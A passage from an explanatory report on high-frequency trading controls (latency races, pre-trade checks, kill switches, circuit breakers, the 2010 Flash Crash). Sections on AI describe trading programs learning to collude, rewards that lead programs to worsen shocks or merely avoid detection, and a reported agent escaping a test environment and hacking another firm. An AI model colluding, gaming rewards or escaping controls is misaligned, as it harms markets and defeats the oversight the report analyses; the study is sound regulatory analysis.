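Aquilina and colleagues solved this with the exchange's message data, which include every failed attempt to trade or cancel. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain all messages about the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. A device at the outer edge of the exchange's network had recorded when each message arrived, so the researchers could see who reached the exchange first. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders in the same share, at the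 same price and on the same side of the market, at nearly the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade.

The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, which is small enough for random variation in the exchange's computers to change the result. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first even though that message had arrived slightly later than the loser's.

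About 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares took place in races, in which firms acted at nearly the same time. That figure rose to 44% when the researchers counted actions up to three milliseconds apart. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. The cost to other traders comes from the number of races. Anyone who leaves an offer in the order book risks selling too cheaply if the price rises, so they ask for a wider spread to cover that risk. The researchers attribute about a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what traders pay to trade immediately, to races. They estimate that a market design without latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%.

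Spread over all trading outside races, the cost is about 0.0053%, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. It came to about £60 million a year for the whole UK market, which the researchers extrapolate to about $5 billion for share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They conclude that the cost matters to large investors but need not worry households saving for retirement.

A person needs 213 milliseconds to press a button, long enough for 21,000 to 43,000 races of the most common length to run one after another. In practice, with 537 races a day in each of a hundred shares, a new one starts somewhere in the index about every 0.6 seconds. A person could roughly keep count of the races but would be too slow to take part in any of them.

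### Why no firm can slow down alone

Suppose six equally fast firms notice that an offer has become too cheap. One of them made the offer and wants to cancel it, and the other five want to buy. Each has a one-in-six chance of arriving first, so the firm that made the offer escapes the loss one time in six. If any one firm, whether cancelling or buying, slows down by even a fraction of a millisecond, its chance falls to zero.

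If all six firms slowed down by the same amount, each would still win one race in six, and they could all save the cost of the faster equipment. But any one of them could then win every race by speeding up again. Aquilina and colleagues regard the spending on this arms race as wasteful for society.

A slower firm can stay in the market if it gives up on winning races. In London, firms outside the top six made 58%, by volume, of the offers that others took in races. In the researchers' model, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers, but the spread it earns on its other trades can be just enough to cover those losses.

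The races also affect how firms design their controls. If a check takes two microseconds longer, a firm can lose a race it would have won by one microsecond. Firms that compete on speed therefore have a reason to keep their checks short, even if their managers would prefer to be more careful. This pressure is weaker when every firm must make the same check, or when the exchange changes the rules, for example by adding a deliberate delay or holding auctions at fixed intervals. Some of the control over an individual trade therefore lies with exchanges and regulators, which can slow all firms down at once.

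### Strategies that programs learn from data

In the example above, someone at the firm wrote the trading rule and could explain each part of it. Computers can also learn rules from data, and how much they learn varies widely.

According to a survey of trading firms by the Dutch regulator AFM, which Hall summarises, machine learning was already widespread among them by 2024. But most of it was linear and logistic regression, which multiply each input, such as the balance between buy and sell orders, by a weight and add up the results. A person still chooses the inputs and the form of the rule, and the computer finds the weights that would have predicted past prices best. People can then inspect the weights and question any that look wrong.

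Deep neural networks are harder to inspect because they pass their inputs through many layers of such calculations and can have billions of weights. Hall's speech in May 2024 was a thought experiment about what would happen if trading firms let such networks choose and execute trades. He stressed that he was describing possible future risks, not anything he saw in the market. He said a network can go wrong either because it fails to pursue the goal its designers set or because they set the wrong goal.

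His example of the first is a well-known experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly switch a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching would find it very hard to tell whether the program had made an error or found something important in the prices. In terms of the tracking condition, the program would have changed its behaviour although no relevant reason had changed.

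The second failure concerns the reward, the quantity that training teaches a program to increase. Hall imagines a program that learns to profit from predicting other traders' orders. If it earned most when markets were unstable, it might learn to make a shock worse, and nobody would notice on ordinary days. The program would very closely track one of the firm's reasons, its wish for profit, but not its more distal reasons, such as obeying the rules on market abuse, unless the designers had found a way to include them in the reward.

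In a small simulation, the choice of reward affected how often market stress occurred and how long it lasted. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of program in the same environment, using pilot data on the hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Programs with a herd-follower's reward produced the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while those with a manipulator's reward produced the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour rather than rely on one uniform limit. Hourly cryptocurrency trading differs greatly from microsecond trading in shares, so the result is only suggestive for high-frequency firms.

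Hall argues that a manager who relies on a simplified explanation of a complex network is responsible if the network behaves differently from that explanation, because the manager chose the complex network over a simpler one. He suggests training computer programs on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they have learned to comply or only to avoid detection. He also mentions a safer practice, which he believes firms already follow, of using deep learning to search for new signals but trading on them with simpler, more predictable algorithms. This seems the most useful of his suggestions for meaningful human control, because people can then examine the algorithm that sends the orders.

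The economist Markus Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that an AI agent may represent the world so differently from people that nobody can translate its decision rule into human concepts. Its objectives could then differ from its owner's without anyone being able to detect it. If he is right, this threatens the tracing condition in particular, because no one at the firm would understand what the program can do. A firm can still test the program without understanding the network, by changing the inputs and watching the orders, but such tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks of trying.

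### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can learn to do things their designers never specified. The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs with private information learned by trial and error, each rewarded only for its own profit. Hall reports that in some conditions the programs earned almost as much as a cartel would have, although they had no agreement and nobody had told them to cooperate.

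The programs reached this result in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned price-trigger strategies. A program using such a strategy trades gently, which keeps the price favourable for all the programs, as long as it can infer from the price that the others are doing the same. If the price moves too far, the program trades aggressively, which takes away the others' profits and makes it costly for them to compete harder. When prices contained a lot of noise, the programs could not detect each other's behaviour as well, but they all learned to trade too cautiously, with much the same effect on profits. In both cases, prices reflected less of the available information and other traders found it harder to trade.

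Price-trigger strategies are a familiar result in game theory. When players repeat a game many times, each may do better by cooperating until another player stops. The simulation is therefore good reason to think that profit-seeking programs can learn to collude, but it does not show how often they would do so in a real market, where many more firms trade and conditions keep changing.

The owners of such programs might well welcome the profits. But if a firm wants both high profits and fair competition and trains a program only on profits, the program pursues profits at the expense of fair competition, and the firm's records contain no decision to collude. Somebody would have to look for collusion in the pattern of trades, preferably in a test with several learning programs, since a program tested alone has no other program to collude with.

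### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Regulators also worry that many programs will do the same thing at the same time. Hall expects that if trading firms move to neural networks, they will gradually settle on the same best design and data. In his view, markets are resilient partly because human traders have limited and different knowledge. He compares the possible result to the late 1990s, when many firms used similar mathematical strategies and the hedge fund LTCM nearly collapsed. He presents this as an intuition and accepts that a market of AI traders could be just as diverse as a market of people.

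Herding in a narrower sense means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an earlier laboratory experiment in which 32 financial professionals each received a private signal about an asset's value, saw what others had done, and decided how to trade. In place of the professionals, Hansen and Lee gave closely matching instructions to four large language models, programs that process and produce text, and averaged the results.

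The models followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded it because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and usually traded against the trend when they did. Hansen and Lee call decisions based on private information rational, but found that the models relied on it too much, since other people's trades can contain useful information. When told how to maximise profit, the models took more account of earlier trades where this was profitable, but remained reluctant to follow the herd.

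One variation of the experiment, which used colours to label the signals, is especially relevant to tracking. The results hardly changed when Hansen and Lee used green for a signal that the asset was probably valuable and red for one that it probably was not. When they swapped the two colours and explained the new meaning, the models made very few rational decisions. The asset and the instructions to make money were the same, but the models apparently still treated red as a bad sign. A firm would want to know this before letting such a model trade, and good results with the usual colours would not have revealed it.

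The experiment used models that were already well behind the leading ones by late 2026, and newer models may not make the same mistake. It also doesn't show what would happen if thousands of traders used the same model. Even if each relied on its own information, they might all reach the same conclusion because they received the same news and processed it the same way.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, was still working on a test closer to that situation, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) uses language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. It compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, and studies which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project concerns how managers divide money between investments over time, a much slower decision than a high-frequency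 trade.

### Language models are too slow to race

AI agents based on language models can't do high-frequency trading themselves. A language model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time. Even at a thousand pieces per second, each piece would take 1,000 microseconds, over 300 times as long as the fastest firms on Eurex need for a complete response. A reasoned decision takes many pieces. Such an agent could still choose the parameters of a fast program, write its code or decide when to run it. It would then be making decisions that people now make beforehand, and through which they exercise most of their control over high-frequency trading.

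The Bank of England's warnings have become more specific as agents have spread. In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 11 November 2026, he spoke on the subject again at a workshop on quantitative finance, in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of offers that other traders rely on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

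Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that firms made only limited use of AI agents in the functions most important to the financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports the results of an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Among the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, including customer service and payments as well as trading.

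The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in June 2026 that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly, according to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext. Many human traders expect the change to take longer. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that they think the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships will keep them in work for a while.

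## Limits, kill switches and trading halts

Firms and exchanges limit the harm from bad orders with controls that either act automatically or let people step in afterwards. The table lists the main ones in roughly the order they would apply to a faulty program's orders. The last two rows describe US stock markets.

| Control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Who sets it | Who can override it |
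|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a limit on price, value or size, or the program sends too many messages | Microseconds | The trading firm or its broker | In the EU, a designated person, for one trade at a time |
| Execution throttle | A strategy has repeated a set number of times | As soon as the count reaches the limit | The trading firm | A designated member of staff, who restarts the system |
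| Real-time alert | Trading looks unexpected or disorderly | Within five seconds in the EU, plus the time people take | The firm and the exchange | Staff decide whether to act |
| Kill switch | Usually a person's decision | As soon as somebody uses it | The trading firm | Whoever the firm authorises to resume trading |
| Price band | A share's price moves too far from its recent average | At once, with a pause after 15 seconds | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | No trader |
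| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | At once | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | No trader |

### Pre-trade checks

Suppose a firm's pre-trade check limits each order to 50,000 shares and to prices within 5% of the last trade. The check blocks an order for a million shares. If the last trade was at £10.01, it also blocks an order to buy at £12.

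In the United States, the main law on these checks is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without passing them through any of the broker's checks. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers who provide this kind of access as well as to those who trade for themselves. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to:

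- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- reject orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- block orders that break legal requirements, or that come from people who may not trade the security
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved
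- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The customer cannot change them, which matters because a customer who competes on speed would like short checks and wide limits. The broker may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it cannot hand over the limits on credit, price and size. The broker remains responsible for all the controls, including any checks it hands over.

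The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker decides what limits are appropriate. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. This makes it easier to identify a person who is answerable for the limits. However, the tracing condition also requires that person to understand what the limits would and would not stop, and certification does not guarantee that understanding.

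*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, is the EU's technical standard for firms that use algorithmic trading, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. It requires four checks on every order: a price collar, a maximum value, a maximum volume and a limit on the number of messages. Firms must also use "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a strategy has run and, at a set number, switch the system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

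Firms sometimes want to send an order that a check has blocked, such as an unusually large sale for a pension fund. RTS 6 allows this only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This puts a human fully in the loop, which is practical because the blocked order can wait.

### Testing before the first order

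RTS 6 also regulates the period before an algorithm trades, when people have the most time to think. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. It must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in a stressed market, and that staff can switch it off if necessary. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise its use. The firm must record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

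Before an algorithm goes live, the firm sets limits on how many securities it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many exchanges it may use. The European Commission says these limits should be cautious and staff should watch a newly introduced algorithm more closely, even if it has already worked well on another exchange.

Once a year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that it reached in the previous six months. This standard is clear, but a firm faces an easier test after six quiet months than after a crisis. The doubled load also tests mainly whether the equipment can keep up, and an algorithm could process every message but still misinterpret them.

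These duties have changed little since the EU wrote them. The FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the British regulator's online copy of this part of the standard, shows an update on 23 October 2025, but its article on testing is dated 1 January 2021. ESMA's 2026 briefing added no binding rules.

### Alerts and the people who read them

Pre-trade checks miss problems that appear only across many orders. For example, a program with a frozen price feed can send thousands of orders, each of normal size and at a plausible price. The trader and the risk control staff who monitor the algorithm in real time must catch these problems. RTS 6 requires the risk control function to be independent of the trader and able to challenge them. This matters because a trader may be slow to stop a strategy that has been making money.

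The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* requires exchanges to watch orders in real time, limit the flow of messages, and also produce their own alerts within five seconds. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders per second can send 5,000 before either alert is due.

No such deadline applies to the person who reads the alert. RTS 6 requires action "as soon as possible", and its preamble allows for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. This is understandable, since a law cannot make people think faster, but a firm can meet the five-second deadline and still take many minutes to stop a faulty program. RTS 6 aims to shorten this delay indirectly by requiring that staff have the skills to follow up on alerts, that the firm test its emergency contacts, and that compliance staff always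 be able to reach whoever controls the kill switch.

Firms have longer to detect market manipulation. Their automated surveillance systems must raise an alert by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. A program that had learned to manipulate prices could trade for a whole day before anyone had to look at it.

### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a firm's or algorithm's unfilled orders and stops new ones. RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unfilled orders on any or all exchanges. Unless the firm knows which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, it would have to cancel everything to stop one algorithm.

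Strictly, that article covers only the cancellation of orders. If staff cancelled a faulty program's orders but left the program running, it could send new ones within microseconds. Other parts of the standard require the firm to be able to switch off an algorithm or a whole trading system. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, though a broker could get much the same result by reducing a customer's credit threshold to zero.

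A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. If a program has bought ten million shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after the program stops, and loses money if the price falls. Sudden withdrawal can also harm other traders, particularly if the firm supplies many of the offers in the order book. RTS 6 therefore requires a policy on when to use the kill function and a way of shutting systems down without creating disorder. Staff need to agree on that policy beforehand, because someone who first weighs the firm's losses against the effect on the market during an emergency will probably hesitate.

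### What a minute costs

The cost of relying on a person depends on how fast the program loses money and how long the person takes:

loss before the stop = loss per second × (time to the alert + time to understand it + time to act).

Suppose a faulty program repeatedly buys 500 shares at £10.02 and sells them at £10.00. It loses £10 each time, 100 times per second, or £1,000 per second. An alert appears after five seconds. A trader takes a minute to work out that the orders are a mistake and which program is sending them, then ten seconds to stop it. The loss after those 75 seconds is £75,000. If the trader first assumes that the alert is false and stops the program only after 20 minutes, the loss is £1.2 million.

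A throttle that switches the program off after 200 repetitions would stop it in two seconds, at a cost of £2,000. The difference grows if the program runs ten times as fast.

| What stops the program | Loss at 100 trades and resales per second | Loss at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| A person, after 75 seconds | £75,000 | £750,000 |
| A person, after 20 minutes | £1,200,000 | £12,000,000 |
| A throttle, after 200 repetitions | £2,000 | £2,000 |

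A throttle that counts repetitions rather than seconds allows the same loss no matter how fast the machine runs. Human attention, however, becomes less effective as a safeguard in proportion to the machine's speed.

The example assumes a constant loss. In practice, a program that keeps buying pushes the price up and pays more each time, so a delay can lead to a larger loss than the one given by the formula. The throttle also has to be tight. If profitable strategies kept reaching the limit on busy days, the firm might raise it to 20,000 repetitions. The throttle would then allow a loss of £200,000, more than the loss when a person acted in 75 seconds. But a tight limit can stop a sound strategy halfway, after the firm has bought shares but before it has sold the futures meant to protect it.

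People are still better at noticing problems that nobody foresaw. A hard limit responds only to the quantity it measures, whereas a trader can see that orders make no sense when the news has not changed. Limits and people work best together when the limit stops the program and a person decides whether it may restart. If that person is busy or unsure, the program stays off, whereas with only an alert it would keep running.

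### Price bands for single shares

A firm's own controls protect other people only if the firm sets them well. Exchanges add limits that apply to everyone. In the United States, the "limit up-limit down" plan sets a price band for each share, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. The exchanges introduced the plan in 2013, after the crash of May 2010, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019.

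The centre of the band is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, which the system updates when it has moved by at least 1%. The width depends on the share:

| Share price | Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indices, and some exchange-traded funds | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | The same |

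In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for the first group and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

If a large company's shares have averaged $100, the band runs from $95 to $105. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and no buyer accepts it, the share enters a "limit state". If the offers at $95 are not all bought or cancelled within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes. It then restarts trading with an auction, and can extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still too far apart.

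The 15 seconds are mainly useful to programs, which can send new offers to buy. The five minutes give people time to check a price feed, call another firm or look for news. A firm can also use the pause to withdraw an algorithm before it loses more money.

The bands can cause trouble when too many shares reach them at once. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value funds when some of those shares had stopped trading. Each pause followed the rule, but together they removed information that people and programs needed. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

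### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the crash of October 1987. The current American thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall | Up to 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
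| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. A rise in the index never causes a halt. EU law requires exchanges to be able to pause trading after a large price movement but lets them set their own thresholds.

The 7% halt occurred on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On three of them, the index still closed more than 7% down. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors had bad news to consider, and a halt should give them time to do so without forcing them to a particular conclusion.

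In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on the first day of trading. Three days later, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a second halt stopped them. Economists call this a magnet effect. Limits protect people but also change their behavior, so those who set limits have to anticipate the response. Trading programs could learn to respond in the same way, and faster.

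### Slowing every order

Halts interrupt trading only after something has gone wrong, but some exchanges slow down ordinary trading. The best known is IEX, an American exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 61 kilometres of coiled optical fibre.

The delay protects orders whose price IEX adjusts automatically to follow prices on other exchanges. Data on price changes elsewhere reaches IEX's own computer without passing through the coil, so the computer can update these orders before a fast firm's attempt to trade at the old price arrives. An ordinary order at a fixed price is not protected, because the owner's cancellation has to travel through the coil too. The coil delays every firm equally, so a firm that was one microsecond ahead of its rivals stays one microsecond ahead.

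Other exchanges delay only the orders that would trade immediately, to give firms time to cancel out-of-date offers. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that it raised trading costs on other exchanges, while a Bank of Canada study by Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that it affected costs across the market. Critics object that a one-sided delay lets firms advertise prices that they can withdraw when somebody tries to accept them. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe EDGA's proposal for a four-millisecond delay of this kind because the exchange had not shown that it would treat traders fairly.

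### Replacing the race with auctions

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that exchanges should stop processing orders one at a time and instead hold frequent batch auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived during the interval, find the price at which supply met demand, and carry out all the trades at that price. Orders that did not trade could stay for the next auction. If several orders from the same interval had an equal claim to trade, the exchange would choose among them at random, not by arrival time.

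They supported the proposal with data on two investments that follow the S&P 500, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices moved almost exactly together over minutes but showed almost no correlation over a single millisecond, which left brief chances to buy one and sell the other at a profit. As competition made traders faster, the typical chance shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed.

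Batch auctions would reduce the value of being slightly faster. If one firm is faster than another by a time d, and auctions take place every T, the lead matters only for news that arrives in the last d before an auction, which is a fraction d/T of all news. With a lead of 10 microseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that fraction is 1 in 10,000. Firms that receive the same news in time for an auction must compete on price instead. If a share's value rises from £10.01 to £10.04 and five firms want to buy at an old offer of £10.02, they bid against each other until the price approaches £10.04, so the seller loses little even without cancelling the offer.

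The evidence that races are costly is fairly strong. Aquilina and colleagues, for example, estimate that ending them would cut the cost of immediate trading by 17%. The practical objections to auctions are more serious than the theoretical ones. A single exchange that switched to auctions could lose business to rivals that traded continuously, and exchanges that make money selling faster connections have little reason to end the race. Auctions are workable, though, as Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every few seconds until it moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

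Neither IEX's delay nor batch auctions would give people time to judge a trade. The delay is about 1/600 of the 213 milliseconds a person needs to press a button, and a tenth of a second between auctions is less than half of that time. If auctions ran once a second, a person could notice each result, but each stock would have 30,600 auctions in a trading day of eight and a half hours. Batch auctions would mostly end one kind of race between machines, while a delay like IEX's protects only some orders from it.

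Batch auctions could still improve human control indirectly, by reducing the pressure on firms to keep their checks short. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a check that takes two extra microseconds would matter for only one piece of news in 50,000, and a one-millisecond check for only one in 100. Firms could run more thorough checks, such as comparing an order with recent orders and with prices on several exchanges. People would still set the limits in advance, but they would have less reason to keep them crude.

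### Stops for AI agents

These controls are all designed for a program that trades through a known channel and a person who can intervene on a slower time scale. Regulators now ask whether these conditions will still hold if AI agents plan and carry out trades themselves. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a central banking conference in Sintra on 30 June that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary.

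Breeden also suggested research into new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She did not propose a rule. The same research could examine whether markets with many agents are resilient enough, and whether designers could build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Breeden wants regulators to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain models' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses them properly.

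A market-wide stop for AI would be harder to design than the existing halts. A 7% fall in an index is easy to measure, and the halt applies to everyone, so nobody has to find the cause. A stop aimed only at faulty models would have to identify their orders and distinguish a shared error from a shared reaction to real news. Stopping all AI trading might remove many of the offers that other traders rely on. A general halt, followed by a human decision about which agents may return, therefore seems more practical.

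Other officials have questioned the emphasis on individual approvals. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. They were discussing the governance of generative AI in general, but the argument is stronger for high-frequency trading, where individual approval is impossible.

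In a draft report in June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) set out 12 sound practices for adopting AI, from which boards and senior managers could choose. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft included kill switches and distinguished six forms of human oversight, ranging from approval of every decision, through intervention only in exceptional cases, to high-level command. It also described firms that give each AI agent its own identifier, much as RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm sent each order.

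The FSB's final guidance in October was stricter about agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change was sensible because a manager can often rely on an employee to notice when an instruction no longer makes sense, while an agent may keep following it.

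Approval triggers fit Breeden's position better than they may seem to because, like throttles, they let a firm reserve human judgement for the few actions that can wait for it. An agent that moves money between investments once a day has time for a person to approve an unusually large sale. A program that sends orders in microseconds does not, but a throttle can stop it and leave the decision to restart to a person.

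AI agents could also speed up decisions that people still have time to supervise. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond when many people want their money at once. Business Quarter reports that this could happen even if every agent worked as intended. Stock exchange circuit breakers would not stop withdrawals from a bank, and they would help less in the stock market if thousands of agents reached the same conclusion during a 15-minute halt and all sold when trading resumed.

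The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to align and control single agents and groups of agents. In one incident in July, according to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. An agent with that ability might also get around a trading limit built into software it could change. The American market access rule already stops customers from controlling the limits on their own orders. Firms should apply the same principle to agents by keeping the limits and the kill switch on systems that the agent can neither alter nor bypass.

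## Three trading failures and what people could do in each

Firms had limits and alerts in place before all three failures. The outcome depended on whether those limits suited the orders that reached them, and on whether anyone with the authority to stop the trading knew something was wrong.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most of the following timeline comes from their executive summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

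Traders had been nervous all day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, had already fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held against a fall in price. The bank Barclays Capital had supplied the selling algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

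The company could have asked a broker to arrange the sale, had its staff enter the orders by hand, or used an algorithm that also accounted for price and time. In an earlier sale of this size, it combined manual trading with several such algorithms and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes this time.

The volume setting was dangerous because volume can rise without any new buyers. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume to 40,000 by trading the same contracts back and forth among themselves, the algorithm aims to sell 3,600.

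Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, and they built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it, and the price fell about 3%. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

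At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard prevents a chain of automatic sell orders from moving the price too far when there are too few buyers. The limit for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly 0.6% at the time. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. It then reopened trading with an auction, as it did every morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

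Nobody could have investigated the fall in five seconds. The people who controlled the pause were those who had chosen its trigger and length beforehand. The pause probably helped, because buy orders could build up while trading was stopped, but by then the price had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters.

Staff at the mutual fund company had much more time. Before 2:32, they could have chosen different settings for the algorithm, guided by their earlier five-hour sale and that day's falling prices. They could presumably also have cancelled it during the 13 minutes before the pause. It kept selling until about 2:51.

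### When the share traders stopped

Individual shares crashed slightly later. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved beyond limits the firms had set. The pauses were meant to give people time to think, and people used that time to ask whether the prices were real or a data error, how much money they had lost, whether their computers could handle the volume, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with unwanted shares. Because so many kinds of investment had fallen at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

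Many traders decided to offer less or to leave the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Sell orders kept arriving, and some met only "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms kept in the order book to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in large companies changed hands at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, once traders had checked their data and come back.

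The selling algorithm failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to two relevant reasons, the falling price and the lack of buyers. It followed the company's instruction exactly, but the instruction poorly expressed the company's aim of protecting its investments at a reasonable cost. Tracing is easier to satisfy for the order than for the crash. Somebody at the company chose the order's settings and could have known what they might do. But no single person understood how that algorithm, the fast traders' programs and hundreds of separate pauses would work together, and none of the people who ran them was responsible for the whole.

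### What caused the crash

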